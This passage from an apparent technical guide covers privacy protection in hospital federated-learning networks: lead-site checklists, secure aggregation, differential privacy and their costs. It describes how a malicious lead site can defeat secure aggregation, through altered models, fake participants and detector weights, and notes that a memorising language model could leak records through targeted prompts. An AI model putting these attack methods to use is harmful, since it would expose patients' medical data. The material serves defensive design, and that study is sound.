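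If some patients fail the test, leaving them out of the training data is a poor remedy. They are more likely to come from groups for which medical models already have too little data, so the model would probably serve those groups even less well. The network can instead choose a smaller model, add noise during training or restrict access. Offering the model only as an online service gives limited protection, because many membership attacks need only the model's answers. But it does let the operator limit who queries the model and how often, and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once the weights are public.

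A lead site can expose data by choosing a model carelessly. Bottomly and colleagues describe a well-meaning lead who chooses a large language model that memorises its training data, which someone could later extract with targeted prompts. They add that this could have legal consequences in the United States, where federal rules restrict certain countries' access to bulk genomic data.

A model that has memorised patients may harm them even if nobody attacks it. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), which builds on the *Nature* study, found that training on a patient's past records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed. In some cases the model seemed to rely on the patient's identity instead of signs of disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Hospitals in a federated network are likely to use the model on the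 same people whose records trained it. Before release, they should compare its accuracy on new records from those patients with its accuracy on patients who were not in the training data.

### Operating checklist for the lead site

A careless lead site may well check itself carelessly, so someone from a participating hospital should run or watch these tests. A written policy is not enough evidence for any item. The network's contract can set the deadlines and the consequences if the lead site misses them.

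| What the lead site should do | Evidence that it does so |
|---|---|
| Delete each individual update when the round ends | A search for an update from an earlier round finds nothing on the live server or in a restored backup |
| Keep patient-derived data out of logs | A test hospital sends an update with a recognisable value, and a search of the logs does not find it |
| Give every administrator a personal account | The account list matches the current staff list, with no default or shared accounts, and the log links each file access to one person |
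| Cut off people and hospitals that leave | A former user's login and a departed hospital's certificate both fail when a tester tries them |
| Patch the server and help hospitals patch their own software | A dated list of the version on every machine, with the number of days each security fix took |
| Keep the agreed privacy settings on | A record for every round, and a test in which a hospital's software refuses to send while a setting is off |
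| Close the checkpoint store to outsiders | Someone with no role in the network tries to open it and fails |
| Run only code that the hospitals have approved | The hashes of the jobs that ran match each hospital's own list |
| Test the final model for leakage before release | Patient-level results from every hospital, including the worst cases, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk |
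| Keep track of the released model | A register showing the version, its training settings, who has a copy, what they may do with it and how to withdraw it |
| Prepare for a leak | The date and findings of the last rehearsal, including how long it took to reach every hospital |

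## Hiding each participant's update with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the lead site only the sum of the participants' updates, which is all it needs for averaging. The lead site never sees the individual updates, so it cannot leak or misuse them.

Weighted averages work the same way. Each hospital multiplies its weights by its number of cases, then submits both the results and the number of cases as hidden values. In the earlier example with one weight, the lead site would learn only the two totals, 430 and 1,000, and divide the first by the second to get 0.43. It would not learn how many cases any hospital had, so it could not catch a hospital that overstated its number.

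*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol that many later ones build on. It was designed for phones, which often drop out and cannot contact one another directly, so all messages pass through the lead site's server.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair first agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the lead site does not know. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

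$$\begin{aligned}A:&\quad 4+10+3=17\\ B:&\quad 7-10+5=2\\ C:&\quad 1-3-5=-7\end{aligned}$$

The lead site sees 17, 2 and −7. They add up to 12, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

In practice, the numbers wrap around as on a clock. If they run from 0 to 99, hospital C sends 93 instead of −7, and the total of 112 wraps around to 12. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the update was.

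The hospitals have to agree on masks while the lead site relays their messages. They can do this with a method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Everyone knows a prime number and a base, say 11 and 2. Hospital A chooses the secret number 3 and publishes the remainder when $2^3$ is divided by 11, which is 8. Hospital B chooses 4 and publishes the remainder for $2^4$, which is 5. Each then raises the other's published number to the power of its own secret:

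$$5^3=125\equiv 4,\qquad 8^4=4096\equiv 4 \pmod{11}$$

Both hospitals arrive at 4. The lead site has seen only 8 and 5, and with the very large numbers that real systems use, it could not feasibly work out either secret. The hospitals feed their shared number into the same random number generator, which produces one mask for every weight in the model, so a short exchange can hide an update of any length.

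### When a hospital drops out

If hospital C loses its connection before sending its masked update, the lead site has only 17 and 2. These add up to 19, but the unmasked updates of A and B add up to 11. The extra 8 comes from the masks that A and B share with C, which don't cancel without C's masked update.

To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secret key into shares and gives them to the others in encrypted form. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the secret can be the starting height of a straight line. Suppose C's secret is 7 and its line rises by 4 at each step. C gives 11 to A and 15 to B. Together, A and B can work out that the line rises by 4 and started at 7, but either share alone fits any starting height. If C drops out, A and B send their shares to the lead site, which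 rebuilds C's key, recalculates the masks 3 and 5, and subtracts them from 19 to get 11.

However, C may only have been slow. If C's masked update, −7, arrives after the lead site has rebuilt C's key, the lead site can add back the masks, 3 and 5, and read C's actual update, 1. A malicious lead site could do this deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second mask that it shares with nobody, and split the key to that mask in the same way. If C's private mask is 20, C sends 13 instead of −7. The other hospitals help remove C's shared masks if C has dropped out, or its private mask if it has not, but never both. A lead site that falsely claimed C had dropped out would get 13 + 3 + 5 = 21, in which the private mask still hides C's update. The lead site might also tell A that C had left and B that C had stayed, to collect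 both kinds of share. To prevent this, the hospitals sign the list of survivors they received and release their shares only if enough others have signed the same list.

For 1,024 phones that each sent about a million 16-bit values, the protocol increased the data per phone by a factor of 1.73. The same formula gives a factor of about 1.25 for ten hospitals. With 500 participants and 100,000 values each, the server needed 2 seconds when nobody dropped out and 62 seconds when 10% did. These tests left out the signatures that protect against a malicious server, which would have added only a little overhead. Computing time is therefore unlikely to deter a small hospital network, though all the hospitals have to be online at the same time.

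### What colluding participants can reveal

*The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from TU Berlin, defines the protection to mean that the lead site and any participants that help it learn nothing about the others beyond what the sum of the updates implies. The sum reveals more about the others when more participants help the lead site.

Suppose the updates of ten sites add up to 50. If eight sites help the lead site by revealing their updates, which total 41, the lead site can subtract to learn that the other two total 9. If a ninth site reveals that its update was 6, the last one must be 3. No protocol that gives the lead site an exact sum can prevent this subtraction. A sum of two updates may also offer little protection. If the sites send single-batch gradients, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of one batch twice as large, and some attacks can separate the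 records in much larger batches.

Colluding sites can do more damage if they hold enough secret shares to reach the threshold. To protect against collusion, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold of more than two thirds of the participants, or seven out of ten. The network can then tolerate three colluding sites and three dropouts, and any sum that the lead site learns includes updates from at least four honest sites. But eight colluding sites would hold eight shares of every other site's secrets, one more than they need, and could help the lead site unmask the last two updates separately.

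To limit eight colluding sites to the sum of the other two, the threshold must be at least nine if they otherwise follow the protocol. If they may also break it, the requirement for $n$ sites, $c$ of them colluding, is

$$2t>n+c$$

With ten sites and eight colluders, the threshold $t$ has to be ten, so a single dropout would stop the round.

Small networks can tolerate few colluders or dropouts. For three hospitals, the two-thirds rule gives a threshold of three, which allows none of either. A lead site that also trains on its own data can subtract its own update from the total, so it already counts as a colluder. In the two-site rounds of the multiple sclerosis network, secure aggregation would not have hidden the other site's update from the lead site whenever the lead site trained on its own Brussels data.

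A network should therefore set a minimum group size that counts only participants independent of the lead site. The hospitals' software should withhold its shares when a round has fewer than that number of independent participants, even though this means losing the round.

### Why a perfect protocol can still fail

The security proofs for secure aggregation assume that the lead site cannot influence the numbers that honest participants submit. In federated learning it can, because each update depends on the model that the lead site sent. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious lead site can use this influence to recover a single participant's update.

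In their first attack, the lead site sends the normal model to hospital A and an altered model to B and C. The neurons in the altered model never activate, whatever the record. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so B and C train honestly and get updates of zero. All three hospitals then apply their masks correctly:

$$\begin{aligned}A:&\quad 4+10+3=17\\ B:&\quad 0-10+5=-5\\ C:&\quad 0-3-5=-8\end{aligned}$$

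The total is 4, which is hospital A's update. The lead site can now try gradient inversion on it as if the network had no secure aggregation. If participants return updated weights instead of gradients, B and C send back the altered model as they received it, and the lead site subtracts those two copies from the total.

The attack takes one round, requires no colluding participants and works equally well with three hospitals or a million phones. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation gives users no additional security against a malicious server. Secure aggregation still protects them from a passive lead site or a careless one that leaves its files exposed, because neither sends out an altered model.

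Hospitals B and C could notice the attack, since training would leave their models unchanged. If they refused to continue, the lead site would not get enough shares to remove A's masks. Hospital A, the only victim, would see nothing unusual. The lead site could make the attack less obvious by giving B and C a well-trained model and A an untrained one. B's and C's updates would then be small but not zero, and A's would dominate the sum.

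### Testing for a chosen record

The second attack by Pasquini and colleagues answers a yes-or-no question about one participant, such as whether a particular image was in its training batch. The lead site trains a detector into the target's copy of the model. The detector's weights have a nonzero gradient only if the batch contains that image. In everyone else's copy, the same weights always have a gradient of zero, so a nonzero value in the sum must have come from the target.

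The test used a small image classifier and three collections of photographs. The detector used two of the model's weights, or about 0.0007%. It never missed the chosen image, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images. The lead site needs similar images to train the detector, but they can come from a different collection.

These figures imply a false alarm in about 2% of the batches that did not contain the image. If the lead site picked a person who had only a 1% chance of being in the batch, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. An alarm would be far more convincing if the lead site already had reason to think that the person was a patient at the site that supplied the batch. Even a false alarm can be informative, because it usually means the batch contained a similar image.

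Checking for updates of zero doesn't catch this attack, because the rest of the model trains normally and honest updates also contain many zeros, especially late in training. The lead site could also train the detector to respond to a broader property, such as a rare implant visible on a scan in a hospital network.

### Fake participants

A lead site that invents the other participants can uncover a hospital's update without altering the model. Suppose hospital A believes it is working with B and C, but the lead site controls both. The lead site then knows the masks 10 and 3, and subtracts them from 17 to get A's update, 4. It also receives the shares of A's private mask. A minimum group size does not help if the lead site can make up as many members as the rule requires.

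The remedy is an independent register of identities. Each participant registers a public key with an organisation that the lead site does not control, and signs its messages so that the others can check them. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that without such a register, participants have to trust the lead site to pass on everyone's real keys at the start.

Ten hospitals can set this up easily because their staff can confirm the keys by phone, but it is much harder with millions of devices. A register can show that a message came from an enrolled device, but not that the device's owner is independent of the lead site. Identity checks also don't prevent model inconsistency, because in that attack B and C are real hospitals doing what they agreed to do.

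### Making sure that everyone has the same model

Hospitals can detect model inconsistency by comparing hashes directly, as described earlier. For participants that can communicate only through the lead site, Pasquini and colleagues suggest signing the hashes so the lead site cannot change them. This adds an exchange of messages to some rounds, and phones may drop out while they wait.

The other method mentioned earlier, which makes the masks depend on the model, has less overhead because it needs no extra exchange. In the first attack, B and C have the same altered model, so their masks with each other still cancel, but their masks with A do not. A might add 10 while B subtracts 46, and A might add 3 while C subtracts 81. The lead site would receive 17, −41 and −86, which total −110 instead of 4.

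Both methods require participant identities that are independent of the lead site, which could otherwise answer for participants that do not exist. Neither method suits networks that deliberately give participants different models, such as those that adapt a model to each site or let sites return updates at their own pace.

### Attacks that work with the same model for everyone

A lead site can pass these checks by sending the same altered model to all participants. The first attack by Pasquini and colleagues then fails, because every participant would return an update of zero. With their second attack, the lead site can still learn whether any participant has the chosen record, but not which one.

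Other attacks were designed to work on the sum. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) cites two that still work when everyone receives the same model. In one, Wen and colleagues enlarge the gradients from a chosen class or feature so that the matching records stand out. In the other, Zhao and colleagues add layers that expose individual records. The paper also cites an attack on text, by Chu and colleagues, that enlarges the updates linked to certain keywords and could reveal credit card numbers.

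The altered weights that separate records within one participant's batch may also separate records when updates are summed across participants. If ten hospitals each send the gradient of a batch of 64 records, the average is the same as the gradient of one batch of 640. The lead site could still expose a patient's record, although it would not know which hospital the record came from unless the record itself revealed this.

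A lead site may be able to work out one participant's update without altering the model. In an attack by Lam and colleagues, described by Pasquini and colleagues, the lead site sends out the same model every round and compares the sums from different groups. In the simplest case, if the updates from A, B and C total 12 in one round and those from A and B total 11 in the next, C's update is 1. This works only if participants train on the same data each time. Pasquini and colleagues consider the attack impractical for large phone networks, where most phones take part once. Hospitals, however, take part in every round. A hospital can protect itself by refusing to train on a model it has already received.

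Participants can also inspect a model for signs of tampering before they train it. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, study how to detect malicious models designed to work despite large batches, repeated local training and secure aggregation. Suimon and colleagues describe such inspection as lightweight, but note that participants cannot inspect the whole model if they receive only part of it.

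### Hiding values that only one participant contributed

Many of these attacks depend on a weight for which only one participant has a nonzero gradient. Suimon and colleagues propose per-element aggregation, in which the lead site learns the total for a weight only if enough participants contributed to it. The scheme relies on helpers, called decryptors, chosen from the network's users.

Suppose the minimum is two contributors, and the lead site has again made B and C return zero. Hospital A adds an extra mask of 50, which it shares with a decryptor. B and C add no extra mask because they have nothing to contribute. After removing the ordinary masks, the lead site has 54. The decryptor sees that only one hospital contributed and keeps the 50 secret. If the lead site falsely reports that B contributed too, the decryptor releases the combined extra masks of A and B, say 50 + 30 = 80. The lead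 site then calculates 54 − 80 = −26, from which it can learn nothing about A's update.

The minimum number of contributors must account for colluding participants, who could falsely report contributions. If three sites may collude, the network should require five contributors to guarantee that at least two are honest.

In a test with 256 participants and a model of 5 million weights, protecting 10% of the weights added 7.6 seconds of computing to each round and 21% to the data each participant exchanged. Protecting 40% of the weights raised participants' computing time to as much as 6.4 times that of the underlying protocol. Participants also had to round small changes to zero, which removed about 95% of the values in each update.

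The effect on accuracy depended on how similar the participants' data were. In a test with 100 participants and handwritten digits, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point when everyone had a similar mix of digits. When each participant had only two of the ten digits, it fell by up to five points with a minimum of 20 or 30 contributors. Hospitals with different kinds of patients may be closer to the second case.

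The method also weakens privacy, because each participant has to report which weights it changed. The test for a chosen record depends on this information. A lead site could put the same detector in everyone's model, then use the reports to see at which hospitals the detector responded. This would restore the link to individual hospitals that ordinary secure aggregation hides. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not protect against this kind of inference.

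| Weakness | Remedy | Cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that a participant dropped out | A second, private mask and signed lists of survivors | One more exchange per round | Stopping a round by withholding messages |
| Collusion with participants | A minimum group size and a high threshold for shares | More rounds fail when sites drop out | Subtracting the updates of all colluders |
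| Model inconsistency | Signed hashes, or masks that depend on the model | An extra exchange for hashes; independent identities for both | Sending the same altered model to everyone |
| Fake participants | An independent register of identities | Someone outside the lead site must vet members | Collusion with real participants |
| A weight to which only one participant contributes | Per-element aggregation | More computing and some loss of accuracy | Learning which weights each participant changed |

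### Protocols that need only one message

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, participants have to wait for one another. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have left by then. In the Willow protocol, which appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, each participant sends a single message whenever it is ready.

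A committee of decryptors first creates a public key. Each participant encrypts its update with its own fresh key, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends the encrypted update and encrypted key to the lead site. In simplified form, the three hospitals might add the keys 10, 3 and 5 to their updates and send 14, 10 and 6. The lead site adds these up to get 30. It also adds up the encrypted keys, which it cannot read, and the committee decrypts only their total, 18. Subtracting 18 from 30 leaves 12, the sum of the three updates.

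The keys are short, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. For updates of 100,000 values, each participant uploaded less than 500 kilobytes and the server needed about 0.4 seconds per participant.

Participants have to trust that fewer than half of the decryptors are helping the lead site. A dishonest majority could decrypt hospital A's key and reveal its update. A malicious lead site could also trick honest decryptors by sending them A's encrypted key alone and presenting it as the total. Willow therefore has a second committee, the verifiers, who check that the lead site has added up the contributions correctly and included none twice. Participants must also trust that fewer than half of the verifiers are dishonest. A second organisation could replace both committees, provided that it does not collude with the lead site.

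A dishonest participant working with the lead site could also try to isolate A by combining the encrypted keys of B and C, without reading them, into an encrypted −8. Adding this to the total would cancel the keys of B and C and leave only A's key, 10. Willow therefore requires participants to prove that they know the key they submit.

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap in Willow's security proof at this point and showed that Willow needs a stronger kind of proof from participants. The WillowFold version also makes verification much less work. For 8 million participants, the verifiers check a proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second.

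Committee members have more to do than ordinary participants. According to *DisAgg* (2026), Willow's decryptors go through two rounds of setup and two of decryption. *OPA* (2024) describes a rival protocol that has no setup phase and requires only one message from each committee member per aggregation. Either design may save little time for ten hospitals, because they would probably serve on the committee themselves and so would still have to be online when it was needed.

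One-message protocols still have some of the earlier weaknesses. Willow does not require contributors to have registered identities, so a lead site can still create fake contributors. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding noise to limit what the lead site could learn. Model inconsistency works even against a perfect protocol, so a network that trains a model with Willow also needs to check that every participant received the same model. The lead site could also report a false sum, even when the updates are hidden. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an audit that three servers carry out after the participants have disconnected.

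In May 2026, Google announced its own use of a one-message protocol, which collects statistics for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content (Gascón and Raykova, 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*). Google wants to measure the service's accuracy across many phones without seeing the content that triggered a warning. Small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which includes added noise. The server also runs in protected hardware, but the encryption should keep individual contributions hidden even if that protection fails.

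The deployment shows that Google considers the method ready for use on phones. But SafetyCore uses it for statistics, not for model updates with millions of values over many rounds, so the deployment is not evidence of how well the method works for training.

Phone owners still have to trust that enough committee members are independent of Google. They also have to trust the software on their phones, which Google supplies, because it could send out their data before encrypting it.

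## Deciding who adds differential privacy noise

Secure aggregation still gives the lead site an exact sum, and both that sum and the finished model can reveal information about a patient. Differential privacy limits this exposure by adding random noise, but only if the noise is added honestly, so a network has to decide who adds it.

### The definition and the budget

Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

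$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, and a network's privacy budget is the most it will accept. The term $\delta$ is an allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of occurring without a patient's record. With $\varepsilon=1$, including the record can multiply that chance by at most about 2.7, raising it to 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=8$, the multiplier is 2,981, so the formula places no real limit on this result.

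*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that converts $\varepsilon$ into an upper limit on the accuracy of membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 73% of the time at $\varepsilon=1$, 88% at 2, 98% at 4 and 99.97% at 8. Real attacks are usually less accurate, but above an $\varepsilon$ of about 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

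Noise can hide a record only if the record's influence has a limit. The training software therefore calculates a separate gradient for each record and clips it to a maximum length $C$, just as a lead site can cap whole updates. It then adds up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$, adds noise and divides by the batch size $b$:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2)\right)$$

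The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $C=1$ and $\sigma=1.5$, the noise on each weight's slope has a standard deviation of 0.015 for a batch of 100 records, but 0.15 for a batch of 10.

Every training step uses up some of the budget. Adding up the values of $\varepsilon$ gives a valid total but a very pessimistic one. Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed HDMM*, use a different measure of loss, $\rho$, which also adds up from step to step and converts to $\varepsilon$ at the end:

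$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

One round with $\rho=0.01$ has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69. Over 73 such rounds, adding the $\varepsilon$ values gives a total of 50, while the formula gives 6.5. A second project that trains on the same patients adds to the same total.

### Protecting a patient or a whole site

Record-level protection hides whether one record was in the training data, while site-level protection hides a participant's entire dataset. On phones, the two are nearly the same, because one phone usually belongs to one person. In a hospital network, record-level protection matters more. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the patients are the ones who need protecting, and that the law may even require hospitals to disclose that they take part. Record-level protection also lets each hospital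 set its own privacy budget to suit local rules.

Site-level protection is hard to achieve in a small network because the noise has to hide the influence of thousands of patients at once. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, Tertulino (2025) simulated a network of five hospital care units. Record-level noise gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1.19 to 9.12. Tertulino estimates that site-level noise would have given 100,000 to 1,000,000, which is no protection. Site-level protection may still be worth considering when a site has its own secrets to protect, such as a drug company's compounds.

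A patient can have more than one record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses taxi trips to show that hiding a single trip can still reveal roughly how many trips a person took. If one person may take up to ten trips, hiding all of them requires ten times as much noise as hiding one. Tertulino's source data had 546,028 admissions from about 223,000 patients, so protecting one admission gives less protection to someone who was often in hospital. A network should count everything a hospital holds on one patient as one record, or limit how many records each patient contributes.

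### Three places to add the noise

Suppose 100 participants send updates, and adding noise with standard deviation $s$ to their sum is enough to protect any one record. The variance of a sum of independent noises is the sum of their variances, and each variance is the square of the standard deviation.

In the central arrangement, the lead site adds noise of $s$ once. This protects patients from the other participants and from outsiders, but the lead site still sees the exact sum. Google has trained more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard this way, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. Daly and colleagues say these guarantees assume the server adds the noise honestly.

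In the local arrangement, each participant adds enough noise to protect its own records, whatever anyone else does. The sum then has noise of

$$\sqrt{100\,s^2}=10s$$

The guarantee holds even if the lead site sends out an altered model, because the participant clips every gradient regardless of which model produced it. The penalty is the square root of the number of participants, so it is much smaller in a small network, at about 3.2 for ten hospitals and 1.7 for three.

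Local noise also gives hospitals a reason to work together. A hospital that trains alone has noise $s$ on its update, but the average of 100 updates has noise of only $0.1s$. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, training alone beat joint training when sites added no noise, but joint training did better once each site added noise.

In the shared arrangement, each of the 100 participants adds noise of $s/10$, and secure aggregation hides everything except the sum. The total noise is $\sqrt{100\,(s/10)^2}=s$, the same as in the central arrangement. Each share is too small to protect an update, so the guarantee depends on secure aggregation and on the other participants. Google has used shared noise to train a text-selection model on Android, but Daly and colleagues say the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

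| Who adds noise | Noise on the sum of 100 updates | What a participant has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The lead site | $s$ | The lead site, which sees the exact sum |
| Each participant, enough for itself | $10s$ | Its own software |
| Each participant, one share | $s$ | Secure aggregation and enough of the other participants |

*Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise* (2019) combines features of the last two approaches. Each site adds a small independent noise term and a larger one, which the sites generate jointly so that the larger terms add up to zero. With 100 sites, the independent term could supply 1% of the variance in each site's noise and the cancelling term 99%. Each update would then leave its site with noise of $s$, and the sum of the updates would also have noise of $s$. But if all the other sites collude, they can work out the remaining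 site's cancelling noise from their own.

### When others withhold or reveal their share

If 40 of the 100 participants add no noise, the sum contains only 60 shares:

$$60\times\frac{s^2}{100}=0.6\,s^2$$

The remaining variance is 60% of what the network promised, and the standard deviation falls to $0.77s$. In the 73-round example, $\varepsilon$ would rise from 6.5 to 8.7. If the 40 add their shares but reveal them to the lead site, the lead site can subtract them, leaving the same 60%. The full noise still protects against outsiders who see only the released model.

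The remedy is for everyone to add more noise from the start. To tolerate 40 dishonest participants out of 100, each adds noise with a variance of $s^2/60$ instead of $s^2/100$. If all 100 are honest, the total noise has a standard deviation of $1.29s$, which is 29% more than needed. *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017) divides by 59 instead of 60, because a curious participant can also subtract its own noise. Sedimo and colleagues tested larger shares with 1,000 simulated participants answering statistical queries. When the shares allowed for 5% of participants being dishonest, the error was close to that of central noise, while local noise had roughly ten times the error.

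Honest participants that lose their connection cause the same shortfall. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022) simulated training on phones that dropped out as real ones do in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*. A planned $\varepsilon$ of 6 became 8.6 on one image collection and 7.9 on another. In their solution, participants add more noise than needed, in several pieces that are each generated from a short random seed. Once it is clear who has dropped out, the remaining participants reveal the seeds of the surplus pieces, and the server subtracts that noise.

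No allowance is large enough if the lead site can invent participants. If 99 of the 100 participants are fake, the real one is protected only by its own share of the noise, a tenth of $s$. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) demonstrates such an attack on a system with both shared noise and secure aggregation. It concludes that people should take part only if they trust the server or add local noise, and acknowledges that local noise makes the model less accurate.

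Even if each party proves that it drew its noise from the right distribution, colluding parties can cancel out each other's noise. *VDDP* (2025), which studies noise added by several servers, points out that two servers could choose $r$ and $-r$, which each look properly random but sum to zero. Its protocol therefore generates the randomness so that no server controls it.

### What noise does not prevent

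Differential privacy does not stop a lead site from leaving a hospital out of the average or planting a backdoor in the model. Sedimo and colleagues' protocol keeps participants' data confidential when the server is corrupt but cannot guarantee a correct result. They consider it well suited to companies that collect statistics, because these companies want correct answers. This argument is weaker for a lead site that would gain from favouring its own patients.

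Noise also leaves facts about a whole population visible, because the model is meant to find them. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues describe a privacy-preserving analysis as one that reveals useful information about the population. If a model shows that a certain blood result predicts cancer, an insurer could use this against someone whose record was never in the training data. Record-level noise may not even hide facts about one hospital, such as a high death rate after surgery. Secure aggregation is therefore still useful when hospitals add local noise.

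Some numbers may have no noise added to them. Rahman and colleagues list several in their own system that depend on patients' records but are not covered by the stated $\varepsilon$. They include each site's case count, the averages used to standardise the data, and the threshold above which the model recommends a test.

### How much accuracy medical networks lose

The effect of the noise depends heavily on how many records each site has. Tertulino's five care units together had 466,351 admissions. With record-level noise, the model ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital almost as well as without it, scoring 0.896 instead of 0.898 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure that focuses on the rare deaths fell from 0.255 to 0.215. Chance may explain part of that drop, because the noise-free model's score was above the average of 0.230 for five runs of its method.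 Training with noise took 4.1 times as long.

These values of $\varepsilon$ may overstate the privacy protection. Tertulino enlarged most of the training sets with synthetic records made from real ones, so one patient could influence several training examples, and the privacy accounting does not appear to cover this.

Rahman and colleagues studied the opposite case, HIV risk among men in 13 European cities, with only 59 to 127 people per city. The joint model scored 0.628 on the same ranking scale without noise, 0.553 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 0.524 at $\varepsilon=4$. Cities that trained alone without noise averaged 0.565, so the joint model had lost its advantage at $\varepsilon=8$.

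The smallest city determined the privacy budget for the whole network. At one noise setting, its 59 people had an $\varepsilon$ of 92.9. A site with 1,000 people would have had 20.4, and one with 10,000 would have had 5.2. Smaller sites have a higher $\varepsilon$ because each person's record appears in batches more often. The team had chosen four noise settings by a conventional rule that was supposed to give values between 1 and 8, but the actual values for the smallest city ranged from 22.1 to 224.1.

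Results on medical images are also discouraging. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), two sites added local noise. Accuracy was 55.2% at $\varepsilon=100$ and 75.6% at $\varepsilon=2000$, though neither budget offers a meaningful privacy guarantee. A model trained on pooled data without noise reached 78.6%.

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy at separating normal from abnormal scans fell from 98.5% to somewhat above 82%. Two thirds of the scans were abnormal, so a model that labelled every scan abnormal would be 67% accurate. The abstract gives an $\varepsilon$ below 1, but the methods section estimates about 270 by one calculation and 30,250 by another, so the accuracy figures cannot be matched to a known level of protection.

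Some teams accept a loose privacy budget to keep the model useful. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an $\varepsilon$ below 1 reduced predictions to guesswork, and settles on about 13.4. It argues that the aim is to stop the server from reconstructing exact records. Noise at that level may well do so, but only an attack test can show it, because an $\varepsilon$ that high gives essentially no formal limit on membership inference.

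Networks can reduce the accuracy lost to noise. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) says that simple models such as logistic regression often remain accurate, while large neural networks need more noise. It recommends training a large model on public data first and adding noise only when adapting it to private records. Tuning can also help. At one noise setting, Rahman and colleagues raised their model's score from 0.534 to 0.650 by changing the size of the training steps, a change that did not affect the calculated $\varepsilon$.

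### Choosing and documenting the arrangement

If hospitals do not fully trust their lead site, each should start by adding its own record-level noise, and they should also use secure aggregation. GovTech's reference design also adds the noise before an update leaves the participant. With ten hospitals, adding noise separately results in about three times as much noise as the shared arrangement, but no hospital's privacy guarantee depends on another's honesty.

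If a trial shows that the model is then too inaccurate, shared noise is the next option, provided an independent body vouches for the participants' identities. The network has to state how many dishonest or missing participants it can tolerate, counting the lead site as one of them if it also trains on its own data. Central noise is suitable only if the participants trust the lead site or can check what its server does. If no arrangement gives both a useful model and a meaningful privacy budget, the network should say that it has no formal privacy guarantee and rely on its other safeguards.

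Adding noise locally gives a hospital no protection from the lead site if the lead site supplies the noise software and nobody checks it. Each hospital should get this software from an independent source, set the clipping limit and noise level itself, and keep its own record of how much of the privacy budget has been used. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says organisations need to decide how much privacy loss they will accept, measure the loss throughout training, and have rules for stopping or changing the training when they reach the limit.

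GovTech sets no fixed limit for $\varepsilon$. It asks networks to document why they use differential privacy, how they chose the settings, the projected budget, the effect on performance, and who accepted the remaining risk. Rahman and colleagues add that a network should report the $\varepsilon$ it actually achieved instead of the noise multiplier. For ten hospitals, the central part of the record might read:

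Each hospital adds its own noise, using software it obtained independently of the lead site. The privacy guarantee treats everything a hospital holds on one patient as one record. Each hospital's software stops training when it reaches the limit of $\varepsilon=4$ at $\delta=0.00001$. A patient treated at two of the hospitals could have a total $\varepsilon$ of 8. The guarantee does not cover case counts or test scores.

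## Verifying the lead site's computation

Central noise harms accuracy less than local noise, but participants have to trust the lead site to add it, average correctly, count every contributor and delete what it promised to. They can check much of this if the lead site runs its programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator.

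### From start-up to the public log

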